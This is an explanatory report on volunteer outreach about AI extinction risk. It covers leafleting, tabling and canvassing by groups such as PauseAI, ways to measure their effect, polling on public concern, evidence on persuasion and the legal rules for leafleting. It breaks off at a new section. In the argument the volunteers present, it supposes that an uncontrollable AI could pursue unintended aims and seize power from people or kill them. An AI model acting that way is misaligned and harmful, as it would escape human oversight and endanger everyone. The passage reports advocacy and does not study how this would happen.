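# Leafleting, tabling and one-on-one conversations about AI extinction risk

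## What volunteers do and how its effects can be known

Volunteers in several countries hand out leaflets, staff tables and talk with strangers about extinction risk from AI, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. Most of the groups behind them want governments to halt or restrict the development of the most powerful systems, and hope that a better informed public will demand this. Appealing to the general public is fairly new for this cause. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), rich technology donors focused for a decade on elite institutions. They gave hundreds of millions of dollars to nonprofits and grant recipients who pressed those institutions to treat the danger as real, and people who entered the field this way found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government.

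PauseAI Phoenix promised volunteers "interesting conversations with a wide variety of people" in its notice for an event at Arizona State University, *Tabling to Fight AI Risk (ASU Tempe Campus)*. The group belongs to a network of PauseAI organisations that campaign for an international halt to work on the most advanced AI. PauseAI recommends setting up a table in a busy spot, with a few chairs, flyers and a sign with words such as "AI could lead to human extinction. Change my mind." A student walking past would see the sign first. If she slowed down, a volunteer would ask what she knows and thinks about AI, and offer her a flyer. The flyer might give the date of the group's next meeting, or a QR code for a guide to writing to her representative.

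### Forms of outreach

Leafleting, which PauseAI calls flyering, means handing printed material to passers-by, usually with one sentence of speech. It favours numbers over depth. Animal Outlook's *Guide to Leafleting* advises animal advocates to stand where foot traffic narrows and reach as many people as possible. PauseAI's *Flyering Guide* suggests at least 100 flyers and a couple of hours even for a first outing. A volunteer who gave away all 100 in two hours would average a little over a minute per flyer, including the time spent on refusals, which outnumber acceptances.

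Tabling means staffing a table or stall in a public place and inviting people to talk. Each person takes longer than in leafleting, and the volunteer depends on people choosing to come over. PauseAI tells its organisers to expect conversations with "potentially dozens of people in a few hours" from flyering or tabling. *How to run an effective stall (we think)* gives figures for one campus stall promoting effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The stall asked students to vote for the cause they thought most important. It received about 130 votes and 37 sign-ups on the first day, about 130 votes and 35 sign-ups on the second, and about 50 votes and 8 sign-ups on the third. AI risk received roughly a fifth as many votes as climate change or global health.

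Canvassers go to people, at their doors or in public, to talk about a candidate or an issue. An ordinary canvassing conversation lasts a few minutes at most. Deep canvassing is a conversation of ten minutes or more in which the canvasser asks questions, listens without judging and trades personal stories with the voter. Even with no waiting or walking, a volunteer could hold at most six of these conversations in an hour, and someone knocking on doors will manage far fewer. PauseAI's guides deal mainly with flyers and tables, but canvassing is relevant here because political scientists' trials of it provide some of the best evidence on what talking to strangers can do.

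Volunteers also talk to people they already know, who trust them from the start, unlike passers-by at a table. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Rob Wiblin (2026) put candid conversation with friends, family and colleagues first among seven things ordinary people can do, arguing that people take their cues from those they trust. PauseAI likewise tells organisers that their best recruits will often be friends, classmates and coworkers.

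These methods reach people much more slowly than video does. ControlAI, an advocacy organisation that also campaigns on extinction risk, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A volunteer handing out 100 leaflets a session would need 18,000 sessions to hand out that many. A view is different from a conversation, but the gap is so wide that face-to-face work can be justified only if it has a much larger effect per person or achieves something video does badly, such as bringing a new volunteer to next week's meeting.

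### The argument volunteers present

Volunteers on the street make the case for extinction risk in less than a minute. AI companies are trying to build systems more capable than humans, and they think they will succeed within a few years. Nobody knows how to control such a system, and the companies admit this. If it pursued aims that people never intended, it could take power from them or kill them, because they couldn't stop it. Governments should therefore agree to halt the race to build these systems until someone works out how to make them safe.

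Most of that comes from the sample pitch PauseAI gives its organisers and from a protest notice by PauseAI Phoenix. The sentence about why loss of control would be deadly is the usual reasoning in the field. The sample pitch omits it and goes straight from "we don't know how to control these systems" to disempowerment or extinction as a possible outcome. The short version relies on expert testimony instead. PauseAI Phoenix wrote in the notice for its *AI Safety Lobbying Workshop* that "most leading AI experts" say the race could lead to human extinction. *Get Involved*, an independent volunteer's guide, opens with the one-sentence statement that AI researchers and company leaders signed in 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatures are good evidence that many well-informed people take the danger seriously,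 but weak evidence about what *most* experts think, since people who disagree with a statement don't sign it and this one gives no probability.

Sceptics mostly reject the last step of the argument. They may grant that AI systems are improving fast and sometimes misbehave, but they regard the move from there to everyone's death as extrapolation. Human extinction has never happened, and nobody has a model of it as detailed as climate scientists' models of warming. To many listeners it sounds like fiction. In a comment on *How my students think about AI*, a teacher who had assigned *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, recalled that many students found it "kind of sci-fi and unbelievable". The arguments for existential risk convinced some of that teacher's students but left many sceptical. Those who accept the argument answer that extinction is the one outcome nobody can learn from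 afterwards, so waiting to see whether it happens cannot test the claim. This answer shows why even a small probability would matter, but not that the probability is high, and a volunteer who offers it as proof will not convince a careful listener.

PauseAI's advice shows some unease about leading with extinction risk. Its suggested table sign puts extinction in large letters, but PauseAI warns in its flyering advice that mentioning extinction right at the start can put people off.

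### Who does the work

PauseAI is the most visible of the groups. By its own count, it has volunteers in dozens of cities worldwide, and its national chapters are becoming separate legal bodies that raise their own money. Joseph Miller, who organises PauseAI UK, put the total cost of its staff and activities at about £100,000 a year. The global organisation had agreed to cover this until the end of June 2026, and when Miller wrote earlier that year, the chapter had no money beyond that date.

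PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership. A volunteering notice, *Local Group Leader*, lists it as active in 20 US cities. Unpaid leaders run the local groups, and in April 2025 PauseAI US was asking them for five to ten hours a week. Those hours also cover lobbying, petitions and local press, so leafleting can take up only part of them. The groups can be very small. PauseAI Phoenix, which ran the Tempe table, recorded seven people at one local meeting and three at its lobbying workshop.

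The Torchbearer Community is closely linked to ControlAI, and Gabriel Alfour co-founded both. Its main product so far is software. It reports more than 1,500 users of MicroCommit, a site that gives people small tasks, and 140,000 messages that it and ControlAI have helped send to lawmakers. It has also set up a local group in Wisconsin and helped PauseAI Germany become a legal entity. Vael Gates founded a newer group, Humans in Control, in January 2026, and Jon Warnow took over as executive director that August. The group hopes to make AI safeguards a real issue in the 2028 US election. It is looking for money and volunteers, especially students, parents and people in smaller cities and rural areas.

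Grassroots groups commonly complain of a lack of money. On 25 November 2026, Gates wrote in the roundup *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots organisations were very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. This is consistent with the budgets above, but it is an insider view, since Gates used to run one of these organisations and most of the groups in the roundup wrote their own entries.

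Campus groups outside these organisations do some of the same work. *Printable resources for AI safety tabling*, by an organiser who posts as gergo, describes a table where students voted on the most important topic by dropping ping-pong balls into jars, then discussed their choice with a volunteer. The organiser thought that students received it well, but that tabling in places like the ones the group had tried was "probably not the best use of time" and seemed more useful at elite Western universities with a freshers' fair.

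Other people work alone. *Get Involved* lists seven ways to take part, from a single conversation to a half-day booth at an event, and asks booth leaders to file a report afterwards. Its volunteers need not believe in existential risk. They tell sceptics that they are "not here to convince you", only to make sure people know the issue exists. PauseAI similarly advises volunteers to aim to inform and to look for people who are already worried. A volunteer who follows this advice may do useful work without changing anyone's opinion, which is one reason the number of people who agreed is a poor measure of a volunteer's effect.

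### What would show that anyone changed their mind

PauseAI reports that the vast majority of interactions on the street are positive. Many volunteers come home thinking that most people they spoke to agreed with them. An invented example shows how they can be right even if nobody changed their mind.

Suppose 1,000 students walk past a table and 50 stop to talk. Of those 50, 38 already agree that AI could cause human extinction, and 40 (80 per cent) agree by the end. The conversations produced a net gain of at most two people. The other 950 students may hold different views, which the volunteer never heard.

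The people who stop differ from the people who don't, so a volunteer's sample is self-selected. A sign about extinction strengthens this effect. PauseAI recommends a sign partly because uninterested people see it and keep away. This saves the volunteer's energy, but it also removes most of the likely dissenters from her sample.

The two apparent converts are doubtful as well. A friendly volunteer had just spent five minutes explaining something that plainly mattered to her, and the students may have nodded because it was the easy way to end the conversation. This is social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer the questioner seems to want. If both students were just being polite, the true gain was zero.

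If someone else asked the same 50 people again a month later, their answers would be less affected by politeness. But if an AI system caused a serious accident in the meantime, opinion might have shifted all over campus, and the change would be wrongly attributed to the table. To measure her effect, the volunteer needs to know how the opinions of similar people would have changed without her.

A randomised trial is the standard way to measure these effects. Say the group recruits 400 students for a general survey about campus life and technology. A computer picks 200 of them at random, and volunteers seek them out for a conversation about AI. The volunteers don't approach the other 200, who serve as the comparison group. Because the split is random, the two groups should start out much alike in their politics, their interest in technology and everything else, and both will see the same news.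 A month later, all 400 answer a survey that never mentions the volunteers. One question is whether preventing extinction from AI should be a government priority.

Suppose 110 of the 200 people in the first group say yes, and 96 of the 200 in the comparison group. That is 55 per cent against 48 per cent, a difference of 7 percentage points. (Support could also be described as about 15 per cent higher, but percentage points are harder to misread.) The volunteer's tally at the table was 80 per cent, but her estimated effect in the trial is 7 points, because the estimate subtracts everyone who would have said yes anyway.

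The 7-point difference may still be due to chance, because random assignment makes the groups similar on average but can put a few more worried students in one group in any single trial. A confidence interval shows how uncertain the estimate is as a result. Here the 95 per cent interval runs from about −3 to +17 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. This interval includes zero, so the result is consistent with a large success, no effect or a slight backfire. With 2,000 students in each group and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to roughly 4 to 10 points, and chance alone would be a poor explanation. Detecting small effects therefore takes large trials, which are hard to run for a chapter with seven people at its meeting.

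Many surveys ask for a rating instead of a yes or no. If the students also rated their worry about AI from 0 to 10, the first group might average 5.5 and the comparison group 5.0. Whether half a point is a large difference depends on how widely the answers vary, which the standard deviation (SD) measures. If the SD is 2.5 points, the effect is 0.5 divided by 2.5, or 0.2 SD. Another trial might use a four-point scale and find a difference of 0.16 with an SD of 0.8, which is also 0.2 SD. Researchers can therefore compare the two effects even though the scales differ. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD means that the average person in the first group gives a higher rating than about 58 per cent of the comparison group.

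Refusals are another constant problem in field trials of outreach. Suppose volunteers sought out 200 students and only 100 agreed to talk. Comparing those 100 with the comparison group would bring back self-selection, because the comparison group still includes the sort of people who would have refused. The fair comparison is between all 200 students the volunteers sought out and all 200 in the comparison group. If the refusers were unaffected, a 7-point difference between the full groups implies a difference of about 14 points among the students who talked, with twice the uncertainty. Trials of canvassing often avoid this problem by also giving the comparison group a conversation, on an unrelated subject.

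Simple counts are still useful. The 80 sign-ups from the three-day campus stall are things people did, and a group that wants to recruit can check how many of those people come to a meeting. But the count doesn't show how many would have found the group on their own.

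## Deciding what the outreach should change

A volunteer at a table may want to inform people, change what they believe about the risk, raise its salience or recruit them. Salience is how high a person ranks an issue among those that affect their vote or actions. One conversation can serve several of these aims, but each suits a different listener and has a different test of success, so a group does better to choose its main aim before printing anything.

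### Four possible aims

Outreach meant to inform people succeeds if a person later knows something she didn't know before, such as that AI researchers and company leaders have signed a public statement about extinction. Organizers could test this by asking her a factual question a week later. She can answer it correctly and still think the signatories are wrong.

Outreach meant to change belief succeeds if the person then thinks extinction from AI is more probable than she did before. A rise from 1 per cent to 5 per cent is a big change, but a yes-or-no question about whether extinction is "likely" would miss it, so volunteers who want to measure belief should ask for a number.

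Outreach that raises the salience of extinction risk can succeed without changing anyone's beliefs. For example, it might prompt a student who already thinks AI could kill everyone, but has never done anything about it, to ask a candidate where he stands or write to her representative.

Recruiting succeeds when someone comes to a meeting, comes back and takes on work. It depends on how a few unusual people respond, while the other aims depend on the average effect on everyone the volunteers reach. In a chapter as small as PauseAI Phoenix, two new regulars would make a large difference even if everyone else who took a leaflet that month forgot it.

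Doubters are the right people to talk to if the aim is to change beliefs, but they are poor prospects for recruitment. The best recruits are already worried and don't know what to do about it, so trying to convince them that the risk is real wastes time.

### Where polls show room for change

In March 2026, 34 per cent of American adults felt they knew "just some" about AI and 19 per cent "hardly anything", almost the same as a year earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). They were rating their knowledge of AI in general, so someone who uses a chatbot every day may rate herself highly without ever having heard why researchers worry about extinction.

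The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) directly compares belief and salience, using a poll of 3,008 registered US voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

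Subtraction leaves about 2 per cent of voters who both thought extinction likely and treated AI as a top issue. This means roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely treated AI as a top issue, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else. Because the published figures are rounded, the 7 per cent could be anything from 4 to 11, but very few in that group treated AI as a top issue either way. A volunteer may therefore persuade a stranger that extinction is likely without changing the stranger's political priorities.

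"Top two" is a strict test, since an issue in third place doesn't count. The poll also predates September's news coverage of warnings about rogue AI agents, so AI may rank higher now. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move fast. Jain compares this to the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the US. Polls gave little sign of how badly overturning it would hurt Republicans until it happened. If Jain is right, volunteers may find it hard to raise salience in quiet times, and much of a local group's value would come from already being in place when an accident makes people pay attention.

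Concern is much more common than the belief that extinction is likely. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, found that 38 per cent of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 35 per cent were somewhat concerned, and 25 per cent were not so concerned or not concerned at all. AP-NORC, a polling centre, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September and found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the same poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

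### How wording moves the numbers

A group trying to show public worry could quote 73 per cent and a sceptic could quote 27, and both figures are sound because the pollsters asked about different things. Earlier polls by YouGov and by the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) widen the range.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
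| YouGov, 2026 | How concerned are you that a technology will cause the end of the human race? | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | How likely is human extinction because of AI? | 27% likely |
| YouGov, 2023 | How likely is AI to wipe out humanity? (no time limit) | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | How likely is extinction from AI within 50 years? | 22% at least moderately likely |
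| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | How likely is extinction from AI within 10 years? | 9% at least moderately likely |

*Questions other than Quinnipiac's are paraphrased.*

"Concerned" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people may use it to mean that an outcome is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could reasonably say both that she is very concerned and that extinction is unlikely. Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is even easier to agree with, since it covers a small chance of something short of extinction. The YouGov question about technology used the stronger word "will".

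The deadline matters too. Within one survey of 2,444 adults, the share who thought extinction at least moderately likely rose from 9 to 22 per cent when the period went from 10 years to 50. YouGov set no deadline, so some of its 44 per cent may have had the distant future in mind. (The answer scales also differed, so the deadline need not explain the whole gap.)

The answers a survey offers can affect its results as much as the question does. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when there is one. In a Pew survey with a middle option, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, with no middle option, the negative share was similar, at 55 per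 cent, but the positive share was 34 per cent. Questions about the pace of AI showed a similar pattern. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 16 per cent chose "not sure". Only 19 per cent called the pace about right, compared with 27 per cent in the AP-NORC poll, but the share who said "too quickly" was almost the same, at 63 per cent. The finding that most Americans think AI is moving too fast is therefore one of the more reliable in this area.

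The way a pollster finds respondents can also distort a result. Roser left out polls of panels that anyone can join, and gave an extreme example of the problem. In one such poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3 per cent. Rethink Priorities drew its sample from Prolific, a site where people sign up to take surveys, and then adjusted the results to match the population. A chapter that polls its own campus will face a worse version of the same problem. Copying an existing question word for word would at least give it something to compare the answers with.

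### Informing or persuading

PauseAI gives volunteers conflicting advice about persuasion. On its tabling page, it calls "convincing people one-on-one" one of the most direct ways to have an impact, but in its flyering guide it tells them to "Aim to inform, not to persuade".

The flyering guide reasons that many people would be concerned if they knew what the volunteer knows, and that many others are already concerned but don't know what to do. It adds, "Go find your people!" If a passer-by worries about something other than extinction, the volunteer should accept that worry and welcome them as someone who also wants a pause. This approach suits leafleting because a person who takes a leaflet while walking gives the volunteer a few seconds, which is enough time to share a fact and a web address but not to change the person's mind. It also suits beginners, who can state a fact correctly long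 before they can answer objections.

One argument for trying to persuade people is that facts alone will not change some people's minds. Most voters in The Argument's poll did not say that extinction was likely, and some of them have surely heard that experts are worried and discounted it. Those voters need a reason to think the experts are right. Persuasion may also matter for policy, because a halt to AI development would require large sacrifices, and people who think extinction is a remote possibility could sensibly prefer something milder. Tabling allows time for persuasion, and anyone who sits down under the "Change my mind" sign that PauseAI recommends has agreed to an argument.

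Informing people is also less neutral than it sounds. PauseAI's suggested talking points for curious passers-by include a demand for a global treaty or moratorium on the largest training runs. A volunteer who says she is only there to inform and then produces a petition gives the listener a reason to distrust everything she said before.

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) measured how people react when a campaign admits that it wants to persuade them. They ran the same experiment in the US and the UK in February and March 2026, with 1,800 people in each country, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants each named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read a description of outreach by a campaign that disagreed with them about it. At random, the description said that the campaign wanted either to inform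 or to persuade them, and that they would be dealing with either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. They then rated the outreach on scales from 1 to 7.

The table shows how much difference persuasive intent made, averaged over human and chatbot outreach. The figures in brackets give that difference in standard deviations (SD).

| Rating | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to own freedom of opinion | +0.87 (0.51 SD) | +0.79 (0.50 SD) |
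| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.50 (0.33 SD) | −0.57 (0.41 SD) |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.42 (0.25 SD) | +0.56 (0.35 SD) |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 (0.28 SD) | +0.40 (0.32 SD) |
| Positive impact of the outreach | −0.30 (0.19 SD) | −0.31 (0.22 SD) |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (0.09 SD) | −0.23 (0.12 SD) |

People clearly disliked the idea of someone trying to change their minds, but it had much less effect on whether they would talk. In the US, the fall in willingness was small enough to be due to chance. These averages combine human and chatbot campaigners, and the difference between them matters for volunteers. In the UK, the published coefficients imply that persuasive intent lowered willingness by about 0.43 points when the campaigner was human and by almost nothing when it was a chatbot. The US difference was in the same direction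 but could also be due to chance.

The experiment did not test whether persuasion works. Nobody in it heard an argument, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed. A volunteer who says she wants to persuade people could be less popular than one who offers information, but more effective. For example, 20 in every 100 passers-by might stop for the volunteer who offers information, and one of them might change her mind, while only 16 stop for the volunteer who wants to persuade them, but two change their minds. Whether a listener enjoys a conversation also doesn't determine whether the argument stays with her. The dislike still matters, however. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite older research in which people who knew that a message was meant to persuade them were harder to persuade, and a group that wants to return to the same campus every month has to care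 about its reputation.

The penalty is probably smaller at a table about AI. Participants in the experiment rated their chosen issues above 6 out of 7 for importance, and the campaign always took the opposing side. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect a weaker reaction on issues that people care less about, and few voters rank AI among their top issues. Most passers-by also share at least some of the volunteer's concern. A computer science student who has planned her career around AI is more like the participants, so it makes sense to ask her questions first.

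Informing is therefore the better default for leafleting. I would not rule out persuasion at a table, because an argument might help a doubter who has time and knows what the volunteer wants.

### Whether the worried only need organising

Since 73 per cent of adults already express concern, volunteers have some reason to stop arguing and just find and organise the people who agree with them. If a campus resembled the country, 38 of every 100 people walking past would be very concerned about human survival, and a small chapter could double in size by recruiting a tiny fraction of them.

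Many of these people worry more about something else. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 per cent of adults said they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents. Ron Theusch, a truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was the loss of jobs, including his own. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that job loss is a growing worry among young adults too, which matters for groups that work mainly on campuses.

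Most people who are concerned about AI also don't want what PauseAI wants. When Quinnipiac offered respondents four options for the pace of AI development, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. Thirty per cent of adults is still far more than any volunteer group could organise. But a group that signs up people who prefer a slowdown will have to persuade them later to support a stop, or soften its demand.

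Concern also differs by political leaning. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. A group that recruits only people who are already worried will tend to lean left, and may then find it harder to win over conservative lawmakers.

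The most serious difficulty is that very few people who think extinction is likely rank AI as a top issue. There are at least two possible reasons. They may not know of anything useful to do, as PauseAI supposes, in which case an invitation should bring some of them in. Or they may care more about rent, health care and other problems, in which case most will take the leaflet, agree with it and stay at home. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* noticed the same pattern with climate change, where over half of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed but European green parties had seen no huge surge in support.

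A chapter could find out which explanation fits its own campus. Volunteers would ask everyone who stops how concerned they are, then toss a coin to decide whether to simply invite them to the next meeting or to spend a few minutes making the argument first. If the very concerned come no more often than anyone else, or if the argument brings in clearly more people than the invitation alone, then finding and organising the worried is not enough. If the invitation works just as well without the argument, volunteers can skip the argument and invite more people. Few will come either way, so several chapters would need to pool their results before drawing conclusions from any difference.

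## Running a leafleting session or a table

Most advice on running a session comes from volunteers' experience, and experienced volunteers disagree. The closest thing to a test is an advertising study, *Behavioral assessment of a humanoid robot when attracting pedestrians in a mall* (2021). Okafuji, Ozaki and colleagues hired four people who had handed out flyers before to work in the same corridor of an Osaka shopping mall, one per day. Each spent three 50-minute shifts trying to stop passers-by and tell them about a shop. Anyone who listened to the whole message got a voucher for a bottle of water. The share of passers-by who stopped ranged from 0.8 per cent for the least successful leafleter to 4.1 per cent for the most successful, or from about one in 123 to one in 24. Volunteers with a grimmer message and no gift to offer may do worse.

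A talking robot about 30 centimetres tall did the same job in the same place, and more than 65,000 people passed it. Because it behaved the same way every time, its results allow more reliable comparisons than those of four people working on different days. But some people who would walk past a human will stop for a robot.

### Choosing a site and an hour

PauseAI thinks public university campuses are ideal because they have open areas, predictable busy hours and curious people with time to spare. *Mode 3*, the booth instructions in a volunteer manual called the AI Outreach Playbook, recommends art walks, flea markets, farmers' markets and festivals, where people have come to browse. A group can return to a campus every week, usually at little cost, but students between classes are in a hurry and will more readily take a leaflet than sit down at a table.

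A bigger crowd does not guarantee more conversations. In Osaka, the third leafleter had more than six times as many passers-by as the first, but stopped only 70 people, compared with the first's 46. The fourth had a slightly smaller crowd than the third and stopped 290. These figures don't separate the effect of the leafleter's skill from that of the day's crowd, but they are a reason to judge a spot by how many people stop or take a leaflet.

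Moving to another spot takes time and may not help. PauseAI has found that a slightly better spot might double the number of flyers a volunteer hands out, but that someone who moves every five minutes has little time left to hand any out. If a volunteer gives away 30 leaflets an hour and a busier corner ten minutes away would double that, moving is worthwhile only if more than 20 minutes of the session remain. With an hour left, she would hand out 50 leaflets by moving and 30 by staying, but with 15 minutes left, she would hand out more by staying. A table is harder to move, so it makes sense to visit the site beforehand at the same time of day.

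The smallest share of passers-by stopped for the robot around noon, and larger shares stopped at three and four in the afternoon. That was one mall in summer, but a campus group could easily try both noon and mid-afternoon. If the leaflets advertise a protest, PauseAI suggests handing them out exactly a week before, at the same place and time, since many people keep a weekly routine.

### Getting permission

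American law strongly protects a volunteer handing out leaflets on a public pavement. In *Schneider v. State* (1939), the US Supreme Court considered four local laws, three of which banned leafleting in the street. In one of these cases, from Worcester, Massachusetts, people had handed out leaflets for a protest meeting about unemployment insurance, and about thirty ended up on the ground. The court ruled that keeping the streets clean was not a good enough reason to stop someone giving a leaflet to a willing person. A city can punish people who drop leaflets, and it can stop leafleters from blocking traffic or forming a cordon that nobody can pass without taking a leaflet.

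Governments in the US may limit the time, place or manner of speech on a street if the limits do not depend on its content, are narrowly tailored to a significant public interest and leave people ample other ways to communicate. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that made it a crime to stand within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance, whatever a person's message. The law kept away people who wanted to talk quietly with patients and offer them literature. The court ruled that it restricted far more speech than public safety required.

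Both rulings concerned people on foot. A table takes up space, so a city may well require a permit for it, and PauseAI tells groups to check whether a park requires one too.

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private owners, so a shopping mall can turn leafleters away. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Lloyd v. Tanner* (1972), although a few states, notably California, protect some speech in large malls under their own constitutions. Private universities can generally exclude outsiders too. Public universities have less freedom to do so, but they can require bookings or reserve tables for student groups as long as they treat all viewpoints alike.

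Many universities tightened their campus rules after the protest camps of 2024, and in 2025 Texas repealed a requirement that public universities open their outdoor common areas to everyone. A group planning a session in 2026 should therefore read the university's current policy. An outside group's simplest route is often to have a registered student group book the table.

The US Supreme Court has also protected door-knocking. The fourth law in *Schneider*, from Irvington, New Jersey, required canvassers to get a permit from the police chief, who fingerprinted and photographed them and could refuse anyone he judged to be of bad character. The Court refused to let police decide who could bring ideas to people's homes, but said that towns could set reasonable hours. In *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002), it went further and struck down a village's permit requirement for people promoting a cause,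 even though the permits were free and routinely issued. Householders can still put up a sign refusing callers, and volunteers should respect it.

England is stricter in some town centres. Under the Environmental Protection Act 1990, a council can designate streets where discarded leaflets have become a problem, and handing out free printed matter there without the council's consent is then an offence. The Act exempts leaflets distributed for political purposes, for the purposes of a religion or belief, or by a registered charity for its own benefit. A leaflet demanding a law to halt AI development should qualify as political. One that only explains the risk is less certain to qualify, so it is safer to ask the council first. The exemption does not give anyone the right to obstruct the pavement or to leaflet inside a privately owned shopping centre.

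### Printing and packing

PauseAI puts double-sided colour printing at around $1 a page. At that price, 100 leaflets cost about $100, more than the $25 to $75 that *Mode 3* budgets for a booth at a community event. Single-sided printing is cheapest but leaves less room for an explanation and an invitation. Some customers of one very cheap online printer complain of long delivery delays, so groups using it should order early.

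The two kits differ mainly in ambition. Besides the table, chairs, flyers and sign, PauseAI recommends only a companion. *Mode 3* asks for two to four people and a longer list:

- a tablecloth and two or three posters or a banner
- 100 to 250 flyers, and 50 to 100 cards with a QR code
- a one-page sheet of common questions and answers
- a laminated card with the script for each volunteer

A sponsor may ship this kit if the group gives at least two weeks' notice. Otherwise volunteers can print the flyer and question sheet at home and write the sign by hand. These are enough for a first session, since nobody has shown that a banner or tablecloth attracts more people.

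*Mode 3* also suggests describing the stall to event organisers as a "community information booth on AI policy". This is fair if the volunteers only want to raise awareness. A PauseAI chapter that plans to collect signatures for a moratorium should tell the organisers so, because they may have rules about campaigning and will not invite the group back if they feel misled.

### Setting up

Guides disagree about whether volunteers at a table should have chairs. PauseAI wants a chair for every volunteer, and its organising guide lists sitting down as one of the pleasures of tabling. *Mode 3* rules out chairs behind the table because people find a standing volunteer more inviting. Guides from other causes agree with *Mode 3*. *Staffing a tabling event*, from the Citizens' Climate Lobby (CCL), a US group that presses Congress for climate policy, asks for at least one person in front of the table.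 *Tips for Effective Tabling*, from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which defends free speech on US campuses, gives the same advice. No trial has settled the question, but it is easy to combine the two positions by having one volunteer stand in front and placing a pair of chairs at the side for longer conversations or tired volunteers.

A sign lets people decide whether to come over, and it may make passersby think even if they keep walking. PauseAI recommends a folding sign at the volunteer's feet even when there is no table. Since a sign also keeps uninterested people away, a group that hopes to reach doubters might go without one and open with a friendly question.

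The wording of the sign determines who comes. PauseAI's "Change my mind" sign invites people to debate extinction risk. It is honest about the subject and attracts people who enjoy arguing, including some who will never be persuaded. *Mode 3* displays the question "Would you trust AI to run your city?" in letters readable from 20 feet away. Anyone can answer it without knowing anything about AI, but it is less neutral than it looks, since most people will say no. It also has little to do with extinction, so a volunteer who uses it needs a second question that leads from trusting AI to run a city to whether anyone could control a much more capable system.

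An attractive but irrelevant opening can go wrong, as it did with the robot in Osaka. Okafuji and colleagues programmed the robot to greet people, dance, or mutter that it was in trouble.

| Robot's behaviour | Passers-by who stopped | Of those who stopped, share who heard the whole message |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 5.7% | 33.9% |
| Dancing | 7.7% | 26.0% |
| Muttering that it was in trouble | 10.6% | 42.0% |

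*The last column leaves out children who stopped without an adult.*

A robot attracted more people by dancing than by greeting them, but a smaller share of them stayed. Okafuji and colleagues suspect that people who had come for a dance lost interest when the robot began to talk about a shop. A stunt at an AI table could fail in the same way if the volunteer has to change the subject once someone stops.

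CCL would probably object to both signs because they open with a threat. It tells volunteers to avoid dire warnings of climate doom and to talk about what the group is for. A volunteer campaigning on extinction risk cannot follow this advice completely without hiding the subject, but she can put the proposed remedy on the sign next to the danger.

### Approaching people

PauseAI gives unusually precise instructions, partly for volunteers who find approaching strangers hard. It advises looking directly at someone, holding out the flyer and asking, "Can I get you a flyer?" It prefers this to "Can I give you a flyer?" because it sounds more like doing the person a favour, but suggests the second version, in a softer voice, for people who seem especially agreeable. It also advises skipping anyone absorbed in a phone or a conversation, ignoring people more than about six metres away in a wide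 space, and never standing in anyone's path.

All of this advice comes from experience, though older psychology experiments give some support to the advice about eye contact. People were more likely to help a stranger who looked at them if the request was clear and socially appropriate, and less likely if it was ambiguous or inappropriate. This is a reason to make the leaflet visible and say the word "AI" early. Some volunteers find that passers-by at first assume they are promoting AI, and a plain sign or sentence clears that up.

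If someone asks what the leaflet is about, PauseAI's favourite answer is that experts are saying things about AI that most people haven't heard, and the volunteers want to change that. The *Mode 3* script has the volunteer name the subject, AI safety policy, and ask permission for a quick question before the one about the city. CCL volunteers start less directly, with "What brings you out here today?", then listen and ask whether the person would like to hear about CCL's work. That suits a fair, where people aren't in a rush, but on a busy pavement the person will be gone before the volunteer reaches the subject.

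### Dividing time between leaflets and talk

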